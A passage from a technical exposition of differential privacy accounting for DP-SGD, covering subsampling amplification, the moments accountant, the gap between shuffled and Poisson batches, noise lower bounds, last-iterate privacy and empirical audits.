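In return, if the records are independent samples from a population, each new disjoint batch is independent of the current vectors, as the standard analysis of Oja's algorithm requires. With repeated passes, the vectors already depend on the records used in the next round. A record could in principle align with the current vector far more than a fresh one would, and clipping would then distort the result.

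Ene and Nguyen use the privacy guarantee to control this dependence. Suppose that, for any current vector, a fresh record exceeds the clipping bound with probability at most p. They prove that a record the algorithm has already used exceeds it with probability at most e^ε · p + δ, because a private output cannot depend much on any one record. The bound has to hold for all n records in all T rounds at once, so they set δ well below 1/(nT). Privacy therefore gives most of the independence that separate batches would, without the extra factor of √T in the noise.

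The comparison also depends on how many records each person has. If someone has k records and every round uses all of them, the records' shifts can add up within each round, and Dong and colleagues show that μ grows by a factor of k. With disjoint batches, μ grows only by a factor of √k if the k records land in different batches, because each record then shifts a different round. If they all land in the same batch, the factor is k again.

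An algorithm can also make several passes over a fixed set of batches. If T rounds make up E passes, each person takes part in E rounds, so σ = √E/μ, and the noise in each average is T · C/(μn√E). One pass gives the right-hand column of the table, and T passes give the left-hand column. In the same example, 100 passes over 100 batches of 10,000 records give noise of 0.001C. This is a tenth of the noise from a single pass with the same number of rounds, but it takes 100 times as much computation.

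## Privacy when each round uses a random batch

DP-SGD usually reads a small random batch in each round instead of all n records, so each person affects only some of the rounds. An attacker who doesn't know which rounds those are has to look for a small shift hidden among many rounds of pure noise. This lowers the privacy loss, an effect called amplification by subsampling. The batches must stay secret, because an attacker who had the batch lists could ignore every round without the person, and the remaining rounds would compose as before.

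### One round as a test against a mixture

The standard analysis assumes Poisson sampling, in which each record joins each batch independently with probability q. The batch size varies around qn, and each person takes part in about qT rounds, or about 100 when q = 0.01 and T = 10,000.

A short calculation shows the benefit. Suppose a round is (ε₀, δ₀)-differentially private when the person's record is in the batch, and let Q(E) be the probability of an event E when it is not. If the person is in the dataset, the probability of E is at most

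(1 − q) · Q(E) + q · (e^ε₀ · Q(E) + δ₀).

The round therefore has a privacy loss of only ln(1 + q(e^ε₀ − 1)), with qδ₀ in place of δ₀. A similar argument covers the opposite direction of the definition. Sampling reduces the loss by a much larger factor when the rounds are already fairly private. When ε₀ is small, the new loss is about qε₀, so sampling at 1% reduces a loss of 0.1 to about 0.001. When ε₀ is large, sampling subtracts about ln(1/q), so the same rate reduces a loss of 10 to about 5.4.

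For Gaussian noise, an exact description gives tighter totals than a pair (ε₀, δ₀). Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, derives it by fixing everyone else's part of the batch. Under Poisson sampling, the other records join with the same probabilities whether or not the person is in the dataset, so the attacker gains nothing from them and can subtract their contributions. In units of the clipping bound, the attacker then has one number y and must decide between

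N(0, σ²) and (1 − q) · N(0, σ²) + q · N(1, σ²).

The first distribution applies when the data doesn't include the person's record. The second applies when it does, and is a mixture because the record shifts the sum only if it joins the batch. Ganesh shows that no smaller bound on the privacy loss holds in general if the attacker sees the model after every round. The worst case is a loss function whose gradient is zero for everyone except that person.

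The logarithm of the ratio between the two densities is

ln(1 − q + q · e^((y − ½)/σ²)).

When the person takes part in a round and the noise is two standard deviations above zero, sampling at 1% cuts the privacy loss of that round from 0.53 to 0.007 at σ = 4, a factor of 76. At σ = 1 the loss falls from 2.5 to 0.11, and at σ = 0.5 only from 6 to 1.6. Sampling hides little when there is little noise, because an observer can tell from a single reading that the person was in the batch.

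### The moments accountant

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) made this analysis practical for neural networks. Its moments accountant tracks ln E[e^(λL)] for many values of λ, where L is the privacy loss of a round. This amounts to adding up Rényi losses at orders α = λ + 1.

Their published example has q = 0.01, σ = 4, T = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Without sampling, the 10,000 rounds would have μ = 25 and ε of about 418. Applying amplification to each round and then the advanced composition theorem gave ε = 9.34, while the moments accountant gave 1.26. The lecture slides *Deep Learning with differential privacy* follow nearly the same steps with rounded figures, going from (ε, δ) = (360, 0.1) without sampling to (10, 0.001) with sampling and (1.25, 10⁻⁵) with the moments accountant. Because a δ of 0.1 gives hardly any guarantee, the early steps are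 worse than their ε values alone suggest.

Abadi and colleagues also proved a general rule. For constants c₁ and c₂ and any ε below c₁q²T, it is enough to set

σ ≥ c₂ · q√(T ln(1/δ))/ε.

Advanced composition requires √(ln(T/δ)) times as much noise. The limit on ε restricts the rule to runs whose total privacy loss is small compared with q²T, which is 1 in the example.

Later work has lowered the example's ε further without changing the algorithm. Huang (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Amplification by Subsampling in Selective Release DPSGD*, states the Rényi formula and the conversion now in use. The dominant term is the expected α-th power of the density ratio, which the binomial theorem expands as

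A_α = Σₖ (α choose k) · (1 − q)^(α−k) · qᵏ · e^(k(k−1)/(2σ²)), for k from 0 to α.

The Rényi loss of a round is ln(A_α)/(α − 1). At order 17 this is 0.0000554, or 0.554 over 10,000 rounds. Converting to ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ adds 0.482, for a total of 1.04. The 2016 conversion, applied to the same formula, gives 1.26 at its best order, so the whole improvement comes from the better conversion. Accountants that track the full distribution of the privacy loss avoid the remaining excess. Their ε would be about 0.95, as estimated from the first few moments of that distribution.

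### An approximation and where it fails

Dong and colleagues treat private SGD as a repeated composition of sampled Gaussian rounds and apply their central limit theorem to the total. *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) derives a simple formula for Poisson sampling in the same way:

μ ≈ q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

The formula holds in the limit where T grows, σ stays fixed and q√T approaches a constant. Its form follows from the density ratio above, which is r = e^((y − ½)/σ²) for a person who is certainly in the batch. Without the person, r has mean 1 and variance e^(1/σ²) − 1. When q(r − 1) is small, the privacy loss of a round is close to q(r − 1), so its variance is about q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1). Adding these variances over T rounds gives μ².

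For large σ, e^(1/σ²) − 1 is close to 1/σ², so the formula becomes μ ≈ q√T/σ. A sampled round then adds as much privacy loss as a round on the full dataset with noise multiplier σ/q. *Subsampling is not Magic* (2024) proves that this relation also holds in the limit of many rounds when σ is chosen to keep the total privacy loss fixed.

At that level of noise, sampling saves most of the computation and adds little to the noise in each average. In the previous section's example, with a million people, 10,000 rounds and μ = 1, using everyone in every round gave noise of 0.0001C in each average. With random batches of about 10,000 people, the approximation requires σ = 1.2, so the noise in each average is 0.00012C, which is 20% more, and each round takes 1% of the computation. Cycling through fixed batches of 10,000 takes the same computation but needs noise of 0.001C, about eight times as much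 as random batches, because the attacker knows which rounds include the person.

The table covers lower values of σ, with q = 0.01, T = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The last column gives an estimate of ε based on the first few moments of the exact privacy loss.

| σ | μ without sampling | μ with sampling (approximation) | ε from the approximation | Closer estimate of ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
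| 1 | 100 | 1.31 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 7.32 | 57 | 43 |

Halving σ from 1 to 0.5 doubles μ without sampling but multiplies it by more than five with sampling. The larger increase comes from the term e^(1/σ²), which is 1.06 at σ = 4, 2.7 at σ = 1 and 55 at σ = 0.5. Much of the benefit of sampling is therefore lost when the noise multiplier is below about 1, and a small further reduction in noise can make a moderate privacy guarantee meaningless.

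The approximation also fails at low σ. In the table, it overstates ε at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.25 it gives μ = 2,981, which must be too high, because the same rounds without sampling have μ = 400 and sampling cannot increase the privacy loss.

With rare sampling, the approximation can instead understate the privacy loss, which is more dangerous. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) studies a single pass with T = 10,000, q = 1/T and δ = 10⁻⁶. At σ = 1.3, a numerical accountant gives ε below 0.031 and the approximation gives 0.030. At σ = 0.5, the accountant's bound is 1.96, but the approximation gives 0.28. Each person takes part about once on average in this setting, so the total loss depends on one or two revealing rounds rather than on the sum of many small losses that the central limit theorem requires. Ertan and van Dijk add that the theory gives no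 rate of convergence here, so the formula cannot certify privacy for any finite run. It is useful for planning, but a reported ε should come from an accountant.

### Programs that shuffle and report Poisson figures

Many programs shuffle the records, split them into batches of equal size and go through every batch once per pass, instead of using Poisson sampling. This avoids reading large datasets at random positions, which is slow, and keeps the batch size fixed for software that has to recompile whenever it changes. Abadi and colleagues say they build batches this way in practice but assume independent sampling "for ease of analysis". Chua and colleagues quote a 2023 survey in which Natalia Ponomareva and others call it "common, though inaccurate" to train without Poisson sampling but report the ε that assumes it. Chua and colleagues name the PyTorch library Opacus as a rare exception that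 supports Poisson sampling.

The difference can be large. These are the 2024 results for a single pass with T = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶:

| σ | ε with Poisson sampling | ε with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 1.96 | above 10.994 |
| 1.3 | below 0.031 | above 0.26 |

At σ = 0.5, reading the records in a fixed, public order gives ε = 10.997, so the random order adds almost no privacy. *Bridging the Privacy Accounting Gap in DP-SGD* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example at σ = 0.4. The run is (4, 1.2 × 10⁻⁵)-differentially private with Poisson sampling, but with shuffling, δ is at least 0.226 at the same ε.

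Equal batch sizes explain part of the gap, because they let other people's records reveal where the person's record is. Chua and colleagues construct a dataset in which everyone else contributes −1 and the person contributes +1, or 0 if the record is blank. Before noise, a batch of b records sums to −b without the person's record, −b + 2 with it if it is real, and −b + 1 if it is blank. At σ = 0.5, the person's batch is therefore four standard deviations of the noise above the others if the record is real and two if it is blank. An attacker who looks only at the highest of the 10,000 noisy sums can often tell whether the record is real or blank. Poisson sampling includes each record independently, so the other records' places in the batches don't reveal the person's place.

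These figures are lower bounds on the leakage from shuffling, since they come from one dataset and one attack. Chua and colleagues conjecture that the dataset is the worst case but have not proved it. For large enough ε, shuffling needs a smaller δ than Poisson sampling does, because a shuffled record appears exactly once per pass, while Poisson sampling occasionally picks the same person several times. In the range that developers usually report, however, the Poisson figure can be far too low. No single correction factor would repair the published figures, because the size of the gap depends on the settings. In the 2024 results, ε with shuffling is more than five times the Poisson figure at σ = 0.5 and more than eight times at σ = 1.3.

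Choosing which updates to keep can also make the sampling rate differ from the assumed q. Huang examines a method that computes a noisy update, tests whether it improves the model, and discards it if not. If a person's record makes acceptance more likely, the record appears in more than a fraction q of accepted batches. By Bayes' theorem, the sampling rate among accepted updates is q times the ratio of the acceptance probability with the record in the batch to the overall acceptance probability. If that ratio is 2 and q = 0.01, the privacy accounting should use 0.02 instead, which roughly doubles μ. Huang limits the ratio by clipping the test score and adding noise to it.

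### Sampling methods that match their analysis

The direct remedy is to use Poisson sampling in the program as well as in the analysis. To keep the array sizes fixed, Chua and colleagues set a maximum batch size B. They fill smaller batches with blank records and drop records at random from larger ones. Dropping records changes the output distribution slightly, which adds at most

T · (1 + e^ε) · Pr[batch size before dropping > B]

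to δ. For a million people, q = 0.01, T = 10,000 and ε = 1, a maximum of 10,800 records is only 8% above the average batch size and adds less than 10⁻¹⁰. They also describe a distributed program that builds such batches from datasets too large for memory.

Drawing a fresh batch of exactly b records in every round, independently of earlier rounds, gives weaker privacy than Poisson sampling. Because the batch size is fixed, a record that joins the batch under the add/remove rule must replace another. Ganesh shows that the resulting shift can be twice as large as with Poisson sampling, just as it is under the replacement rule.

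Balls-and-bins sampling, introduced by Chua and colleagues, is closer to shuffling. Each record is assigned independently and uniformly at random to one of the T batches. Every record is used exactly once per pass, but the batch sizes vary, so knowing which batches the other records are in reveals nothing about where a given record is. The attacker must distinguish T draws of pure noise from T draws in which one, at an unknown position, is shifted by 1. A program that already shuffles only needs to cut its list into batches of random sizes instead of equal ones.

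Chua and colleagues prove that balls-and-bins sampling is always at least as private as shuffling, and more private than Poisson sampling at large ε. In their tests on two advertising datasets (about 46 million and 16 million records), balls-and-bins sampling also had a smaller δ than Poisson sampling over most of the range they plotted. All three methods gave similar accuracy at the noise levels that matter for privacy. However, their accounting program estimates δ by random simulation, so its upper bound holds only with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%, and becomes loose for very small δ.

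Random allocation generalises this method by using each record in k of the T rounds, chosen at random. Vitaly Feldman and Moshe Shenfeld proved that the k = 1 version is asymptotically no less private than Poisson sampling. They also derived bounds that need no simulation, and Ertan and van Dijk cite Feldman and Shenfeld's 2026 work as an efficient way to compute the privacy loss. A developer can therefore keep most of the convenience of shuffling and still report an ε that applies to the program.

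### A lower bound on the noise

All of these methods need a minimum amount of noise. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, January 2026) gives that minimum as a formula that depends only on the number of rounds. The theorem covers one pass of T shuffled batches of equal size, with neighbouring datasets that differ by one blanked-out record. It assumes the usual worst-case attacker, who sees the full transcript, and a person whose gradient can reach the clipping bound.

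They measure distinguishability by a number κ, the separation. Plot the attacker's missed-detection rate against the false-alarm rate. Random guessing gives a straight line on which the two rates add up to 1, and κ is the greatest distance between that line and the best attacker's curve. An attacker facing a separation of κ can bring the sum of the two error rates down to 1 − κ√2. The theorem states that at least one of the following must hold:

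σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln T), or κ ≥ (1/√8) · (1 − 1/√(4π ln T)).

The proof uses an attacker who looks only at the largest of the T readings. With the noise scaled to standard normal, the largest of T noise draws is usually no more than about √(2 ln T). The person's record shifts one reading by 1/σ, so the shift stands out once 1/σ exceeds that value. For T = 10,000, the value is 4.29, which corresponds to σ = 0.233. At this σ, an attacker who raises the alarm when any reading exceeds 4.29 has a false-alarm rate of about 9% and detects the person more than half the time, so the false-alarm and miss rates add up to about 0.55.

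The theorem extends to Poisson sampling with q = 1/T, where the bound on κ is multiplied by 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63 because a person has about a 37% chance of never joining a batch, in which case nothing about them leaks. The same lower bound applies to balls-and-bins sampling and to random allocation with one round per record, because the attacker's test is the same. More data barely lowers the threshold, which falls only to 0.17 for a dataset of 5.8 billion image–text pairs in batches of 256.

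The threshold is a minimum, and any run with a meaningful privacy guarantee needs more noise. At T = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁸, the theorem shows only that if σ is below 0.233, ε is at least 0.98 with shuffling or 0.59 with Poisson sampling. The actual privacy loss is far larger. For the image dataset CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, the threshold is σ = 0.29, and the shuffling accountant of Chua and colleagues gives ε of at least 19.5 after one pass and 219.2 after 25.

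Ertan and van Dijk then trained models with σ set to the threshold. The table gives test accuracy after 25 passes with shuffled batches.

| Task and model | Batch size | σ | Accuracy without clipping or noise | Accuracy with DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 128 | 0.29 | 82.2% | 43.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 512 | 0.33 | 79.5% | 61.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 4,096 | 0.45 | 54.5% | 48.3% |
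| AG News, 136-million-parameter Transformer | 128 | 0.27 | 91.4% | 82.6% |

Poisson sampling gave similar results. However, the threshold's effect on accuracy depends on the task, the model and the batch size. In one of Ertan and van Dijk's runs on the news dataset AG News, with batches of 1,024, a Transformer reached 87.8% accuracy with noise and 87.5% without. The losses may also partly reflect the training settings, which they chose for noiseless runs and kept when adding noise, except for the clipping bound, which they tuned with the noise on.

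Ertan and van Dijk say that their result does not make private learning infeasible. They attribute the limit to the worst-case attacker, who sees every update, rather than to DP-SGD itself. They suggest that other training methods, or privacy definitions that protect typical datasets instead of every possible one, might avoid this limit. The theorem covers only a single pass. The separation κ has no composition rule, so it cannot be added up over further passes, and how it grows over longer training is an open problem.

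## Privacy when only the final result is released

The total privacy losses in the previous two sections cover the release of every round's output. Releasing only the final result reveals less, because the noise added in later rounds also hides a record's effect on earlier ones.

Suppose a record shifts the parameters once, by a distance of 1, and each round then only adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. After one round, μ = 1. After 100 rounds, the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of 10 but the shift is still 1, so μ = 0.1 for someone who sees only the final result. An attacker with the transcript still has μ = 1, because they can look at the first round alone. Real algorithms also transform the parameters between noise additions, so the privacy gained by hiding the earlier rounds depends on whether those updates shrink, preserve or enlarge small differences in the parameters.

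### Amplification by iteration

Feldman, Mironov and colleagues (2018) proved in *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* that later noise still has this effect if every update is contractive, meaning it never moves two points further apart. A gradient step is contractive when the loss is convex and M-smooth (its gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance) and the step size η is at most 2/M. In the toy problem with loss ½(w − a)², for example, a step multiplies the distance between two values of w by |1 − η|. Projection onto a convex set, which moves an outside point to the nearest point of the set, is also contractive.

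The proof compares two runs on neighbouring datasets. After a few rounds nobody can write down the distributions of their parameters, so Feldman and colleagues track a mixture of distance and Rényi divergence. The shifted divergence D_α^(z)(P‖Q) is the smallest Rényi divergence from Q that P can reach if every outcome of P may first move by up to z. The shift z is the part of the difference that noise has not yet hidden. At z = 0 the shifted divergence is the ordinary one. Two lemmas describe how it changes in a round:

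- **Contraction.** If the two runs apply contractive updates that differ by at most Δ at any point, the shift rises from z to z + Δ and the divergence does not increase.
- **Shift reduction.** Adding normal noise with standard deviation ν lets the analyst lower the shift by any amount a, at a cost of αa²/(2ν²) in divergence. This is the Rényi loss of a Gaussian step with sensitivity a.

A record that takes part in one round adds Δ to the shift, and the analyst must bring the shift back to zero by the end of the run. Removing it all at once adds αΔ²/(2ν²) to the privacy loss. Removing it in k equal parts, one per round, adds a total of k · α(Δ/k)²/(2ν²), which is 1/k as much.

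Take a single pass that uses one record per round, where no gradient is longer than L and the noise on the gradient has standard deviation s. Replacing a record changes its step by at most 2ηL, and the noise on the parameters has standard deviation ηs. The record in round t has n − t + 1 noise additions to hide it, so its Rényi loss is

2αL² / (s²(n − t + 1)).

With 10,000 records, the first person's μ is one hundredth of the last person's, and the last person gains no privacy from releasing only the final result. Feldman and colleagues suggest ending the run on public records that need no protection. With 100 such records, everyone else's μ is at most about a tenth of its single-round value.

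Unlike amplification by subsampling, this result doesn't require a random or secret order. It therefore suits training across many people's devices, where an observer may see who takes part in each round, as long as the model stays hidden until enough later rounds have passed. It also applies when the noise in each round is too small to protect anyone by itself, the case where subsampling helps least.

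### A plateau for convex losses

If a run uses the same records repeatedly, every use adds to the shift, and the bound of Feldman and colleagues keeps growing. Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that the growth stops when the parameters stay in a bounded convex set. Each round of their algorithm takes a noisy gradient step on a random batch of b records and projects the result back onto the set. Three quantities matter:

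- D is the diameter of the set, the largest distance between two of its points.
- L is the largest possible length of one record's gradient, and takes the place of the clipping bound.
- η is the step size, at most 2/M as before.

For convex smooth losses, the Rényi loss of the final parameters is at most a constant times

α · L²/(n²s²) · min(T, Dn/(Lη)),

where s is the standard deviation of the noise on the average gradient. Since s = σL/b, the factor L²/(n²s²) equals q²/σ², which is the familiar cost of a sampled round with plenty of noise. The loss grows as it does for the transcript until round Dn/(Lη) and then stays level.

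The proof covers only the last R rounds, because the two runs are at most D apart when those rounds begin, whatever happened earlier. It therefore starts with a shift of D, then splits the noise in each of the R rounds into two independent parts of equal variance.

The first part of the noise hides the record that differs. The analysis treats that record's noisy contributions in these R rounds as visible to the attacker, which gives a privacy loss of at most 16αL²R/(n²s²) by the subsampling bound. Once those contributions are fixed, both runs apply the same contractive updates and differ only in their starting points. The second part of the noise hides this starting distance in R equal portions of D/R, which adds a privacy loss of αD²/(η²s²R). The first loss grows with R and the second shrinks, so their sum is smallest at R = Dn/(4Lη), where it equals 8αLD/(nηs²). Composing all T rounds with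 the same subsampling bound gives 8αL²T/(n²s²), which equals this minimum at T = Dn/(Lη).

For D = L = 1, η = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the plateau begins near 100,000 rounds, and the proof uses the last 25,000. A record moves the parameters by up to ηL/b when it is in the batch. This happens with probability b/n, so the average movement is at most 0.00001 per round. At that rate, two runs need 100,000 rounds to reach opposite ends of a set of diameter 1.

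With batches of 100, this is 1,000 passes over the data, compared with 25 in Ertan and van Dijk's experiments. The theorem also requires a noise multiplier above 8√2, or about 11.3. At σ = 12, the plateau is a Rényi loss of 0.56α, which converts to ε = 5.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ for a run of any length. Because the constants in the proof are loose, ordinary accounting for the transcript would give a smaller ε for runs shorter than roughly 550,000 rounds.

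Altschuler and Talwar also prove a matching lower bound, up to constants. In their example, every loss is zero except the differing record's, which is linear and pushes the parameter to the right. Without that record, the parameter follows a symmetric random walk inside an interval of length D. With it, the walk drifts by about 3D/4 over 0.75 · Dn/(Lη) rounds, enough to carry it from the left end past the middle. An attacker who checks which half contains the final value therefore has an advantage in telling whether the record was used, however long the run.

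This lower bound covers only runs with very little noise. Its constants, which Altschuler and Talwar did not try to optimise, require the noise accumulated over those rounds to be at most about D/32. The drift is then about 24 standard deviations, so the transcript has μ of about 24, which gives practically no privacy. The proof leaves open whether the privacy loss of well-protected runs levels off lower than the theorem guarantees.

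The privacy loss also plateaus when batches are taken in a fixed cycle, after an initial phase in which a recently used record may be exposed. If the step size shrinks over time, the loss keeps growing past the threshold, but more slowly than under composition.

### Strongly convex losses

A strongly convex loss has curvature of at least m > 0 in every direction. Each gradient step then multiplies the distance between two points by at most c = max(|1 − ηm|, |1 − ηM|), which is below 1 for η < 2/M. Differences from earlier steps therefore shrink with each later step, and the argument no longer needs a bounded set.

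The toy problem shows the effect exactly. With all records in every round, c = 1 − η for η up to 1, and a shift made k rounds ago has shrunk to c^k of its original size. Summing the remaining shifts and the variances of the remaining noise gives

μ = (1/σ) · √[ (1 + c)/(1 − c) · (1 − c^T)/(1 + c^T) ].

As c approaches 1, this becomes √T/σ, the total for the transcript. For η = 0.1, c is 0.9 and μ never exceeds √19/σ ≈ 4.36/σ. In the earlier example with σ = 100 and 10,000 full-data rounds, the transcript has μ = 1, but the final result alone has μ = 0.044.

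Rishav Chourasia, Jiayuan Ye and Reza Shokri proved in 2021 that the privacy loss converges for full-data gradient descent on smooth, strongly convex losses, and later work extended the result to random batches. Altschuler and Talwar prove the same convergence by their own method, with a threshold of about 1/(ηm) rounds, up to logarithmic factors. This threshold does not grow in proportion to n. For η = m = 0.1, it is 100 rounds times a logarithmic factor.

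Jinho Bok, Weijie Su and Jason Altschuler made the result exact in 2024 using shifted interpolation. They construct a third sequence of parameters that starts with one run and gradually moves to the other. This lets them bound the attacker's whole error curve directly, without the loss from converting a Rényi bound. For full-data gradient descent on strongly convex losses, they obtain the formula above and show that no smaller μ holds in general. *Mitigating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (2025) uses their result for training without a central server.

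### Adding the noise only once

In the toy problem, noisy gradient descent with a hidden transcript is as accurate as releasing the mean once through the Gaussian mechanism. Reaching a given μ at η = 0.1 requires σ = 4.36/μ in each round. But contraction also shrinks the noise from earlier rounds, so the noise in the final parameter has standard deviation C/(nμ), where C is the sensitivity of the summed gradient. The noise in the single release has the same standard deviation.

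Objective perturbation adds noise once, at the start. It draws a random vector z, adds zᵀw/n to the average loss, and runs ordinary gradient descent on the result. *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (October 2026) analyses the parameters released after N steps. These parameters are a fixed function of z for a given dataset, so there are no separate noisy rounds to compose. In the toy problem, w after N steps is a weighted average of the starting point and the noisy mean, and μ is 1/σ for every N.

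For other losses, the dependence on z is not linear and the proof is harder. The 2026 analysis assumes unconstrained parameters and a generalised linear model, in which the loss depends on the parameters only through a weighted sum of a record's entries. Amplification by iteration also applies to losses without that form, but it requires contractive updates and fresh noise in every round.

### Losses that are not convex

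Neural networks have non-convex losses, so a gradient step can push nearby points apart. Two runs that start close together on opposite sides of a ridge in the loss descend into different valleys, and the small early difference between them becomes large and permanent.

Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, constructed a loss whose final parameter leaks as much as the whole transcript. The model has a single parameter. Everyone else's record is 0 and the person's record is 1. The high digits of the parameter serve as storage, and the low digits hold the newest noisy value v. The gradient is defined by three operations:

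1. It rounds the parameter to the nearest 10, or to a higher power of ten if the noise is larger, to separate the stored total from v.
2. It computes the logarithm of the probability ratio for v, which is the evidence a transcript attacker would get from that round.
3. It erases v and adds this logarithm to the stored total, in digits that the noise rarely reaches.

Clipping would prevent one record from making so large a change, so Annamalai has every record in a batch contribute a tiny part of it. After the last round, the stored total is the sum of the logarithms, and the best possible test on the transcript uses only that sum.

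Annamalai checked the construction with a dataset of ten billion records and 10,000 runs, half of them with the extra record. The settings were q = 0.1 with 100 rounds and q = 0.01 with 1,024 rounds. At theoretical values of ε = 1, 2, 4 and 10, the ε measured from the final parameter matched the transcript's. Hiding the transcript therefore cannot be proved to improve privacy for every loss.

Positive results add assumptions, usually including a bounded set. A bounded set limits leakage for any loss, convex or not, because two runs with clipped gradients are at most D + 2ηC apart before the last noise is added, where D is the set's diameter. The last round's noise has standard deviation ηs, so μ is at most (D + 2ηC)/(ηs).

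Kong and Ribero (2025), in *Privacy of the last iterate in cyclically-traversed DP-SGD on nonconvex composite losses*, prove a slightly different bound of this kind. They study clipped gradients and batches taken in a fixed cycle, with smooth losses that become convex after adding a multiple of ‖w‖². Liang, Zhang and colleagues, in *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD*, presented in 2026, treat random batches and any smooth loss. Their Rényi loss levels off at the order of

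α(1 + ηM)²D²/(η²s²).

Unlike the convex plateau, this one does not fall as n grows. In the worked example with C = 1 and batches of 100, it begins after at least 100 million rounds, compared with 100,000 for convex losses. Lowering μ to about 1 would require noise of about D in a single round. The noise on the parameters is 0.001σ here, so σ would have to be near 1,000, and every round would scatter the parameters across the whole set.

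*Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge* (2023) gave a convergent bound for a non-convex variant of noisy SGD. Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, weaken the smoothness condition too, requiring only that the gradients at two points differ by at most a constant times a power of the distance between the points. Their bound also levels off on a bounded set, but later and at a higher level than the bound for convex losses, and computing it requires numerical optimisation.

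Without a bounded set, Kong and Ribero's results depend strongly on clipping. For nearly convex losses without clipping, their bound after 100 passes over 100 batches approaches 1/25 of the composed Rényi loss. With clipping, their analysis allows a step to increase distances by a factor of at least √2, which makes their bound larger than the one from ordinary composition.

Annamalai's example does not contradict these theorems, because its gradient jumps wherever the rounding changes, which violates the smoothness conditions, and its parameter can grow without limit. To store a transcript, the parameter must also have many possible values that are too far apart for one round of noise to blur together. A bounded set gives a strong guarantee only when its diameter is comparable to that noise, and a set that small cannot hold enough distinguishable values to store the transcript. Ordinary neural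 networks fall between these cases. Annamalai leaves open whether their losses have some property that makes a hidden transcript safer.

### An estimate based on linear losses

Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, propose an estimate of the privacy loss when only the last iterate is released. They calculate this loss exactly for linear loss functions and use the result as a heuristic for neural networks.

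With a linear loss, each record has the same gradient in every round, so the final parameters are the starting point minus η times the sum of all gradients and all noise. In the worst case, the attacker again needs only one number to test whether the data include a person's record. That number is normal noise with standard deviation σ√T, plus k if the record is included. Here k is the number of rounds that used the record, and it follows a binomial distribution with T trials and probability q.

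The table applies this formula to the earlier settings of q = 0.01, T = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

| σ | ε for the transcript | ε for the final result, linear loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 10.5 |

Hiding the transcript helps most when there is little noise. At σ = 0.5, single rounds often expose the record, but the final result shows only the total, which mixes about 100 contributions with the noise of all 10,000 rounds. At σ = 4, no single round reveals much, so seeing the rounds separately adds little.

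Releasing only the final result gives no extra privacy when q = 1. The record then takes part in every round, so k is always T and μ = T/(σ√T) = √T/σ, the same as for the transcript. The final parameters of a linear model reveal the sum of the noisy readings, and the best test on the transcript uses only that sum. Linear losses are convex and smooth, so this case also shows why the convergence theorems need either a bounded set or strong convexity.

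Steinke and colleagues give several counterexamples in which the true leakage exceeds their estimate. In one, a regulariser (a loss term that does not depend on the data) resets the parameters in every round, so the final result reflects only one round. At some settings, one round leaks more than many rounds with a linear loss. A milder quadratic regulariser at T = 3, q = 0.1, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ gives ε of at least 2.274, against an estimate of 2.222. For this type of counterexample, the excess was at most about 3% over a wide range of settings once they took the largest estimate over all shorter runs.

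The estimate fails completely for two other constructions. The first uses a regulariser that moves each coordinate of the parameters into the next in every round, so the final vector contains the whole history. The second has no regulariser, but the remaining records are chosen to preserve one coordinate for each round and amplify any trace of the person. Its measured leakage over 100,000 simulated runs matched the transcript's ε. The estimate is therefore useful for planning a run but cannot certify its privacy.

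### Measuring leakage with audits

An audit measures leakage by attacking the algorithm. The auditor trains many models, some with a chosen record (called a canary) and some without, and tries to tell which models were trained with it. The rates of false alarms and missed detections give a lower bound on ε, because no algorithm with a smaller ε would allow such an accurate attack.

Audits with access to the transcript reach the theoretical limit. Annamalai describes experiments by Milad Nasr and others in which the auditor inserts a canary gradient and looks for it in each update, as do Steinke and colleagues. The measured ε matched the theory for specially constructed datasets in 2021 and for ordinary ones in 2023. Composition therefore does not overstate the leakage to an attacker who sees every update.

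Audits of final models find much less privacy loss. For each experiment, Steinke and colleagues trained 1,024 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, half of them with a canary. They also fine-tuned the language model Gemma 2 on the dialogue dataset PersonaChat, using tokens that never appear in the data as canaries. All values of ε below come from their experiments.

| Task | Batch size | Transcript ε | Linear-loss ε | Measured ε |
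|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 8 | 6.34 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| PersonaChat | 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| PersonaChat | 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| PersonaChat | 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

Smaller batches raised the transcript ε sharply but hardly changed the measured leakage or model quality, with CIFAR-10 accuracy staying between 78.2% and 79.9%. Steinke and colleagues conclude that the large batches developers now favour may not be necessary for privacy. That conclusion holds only if the attacker never sees the intermediate models and the linear-loss estimate is reasonably accurate.

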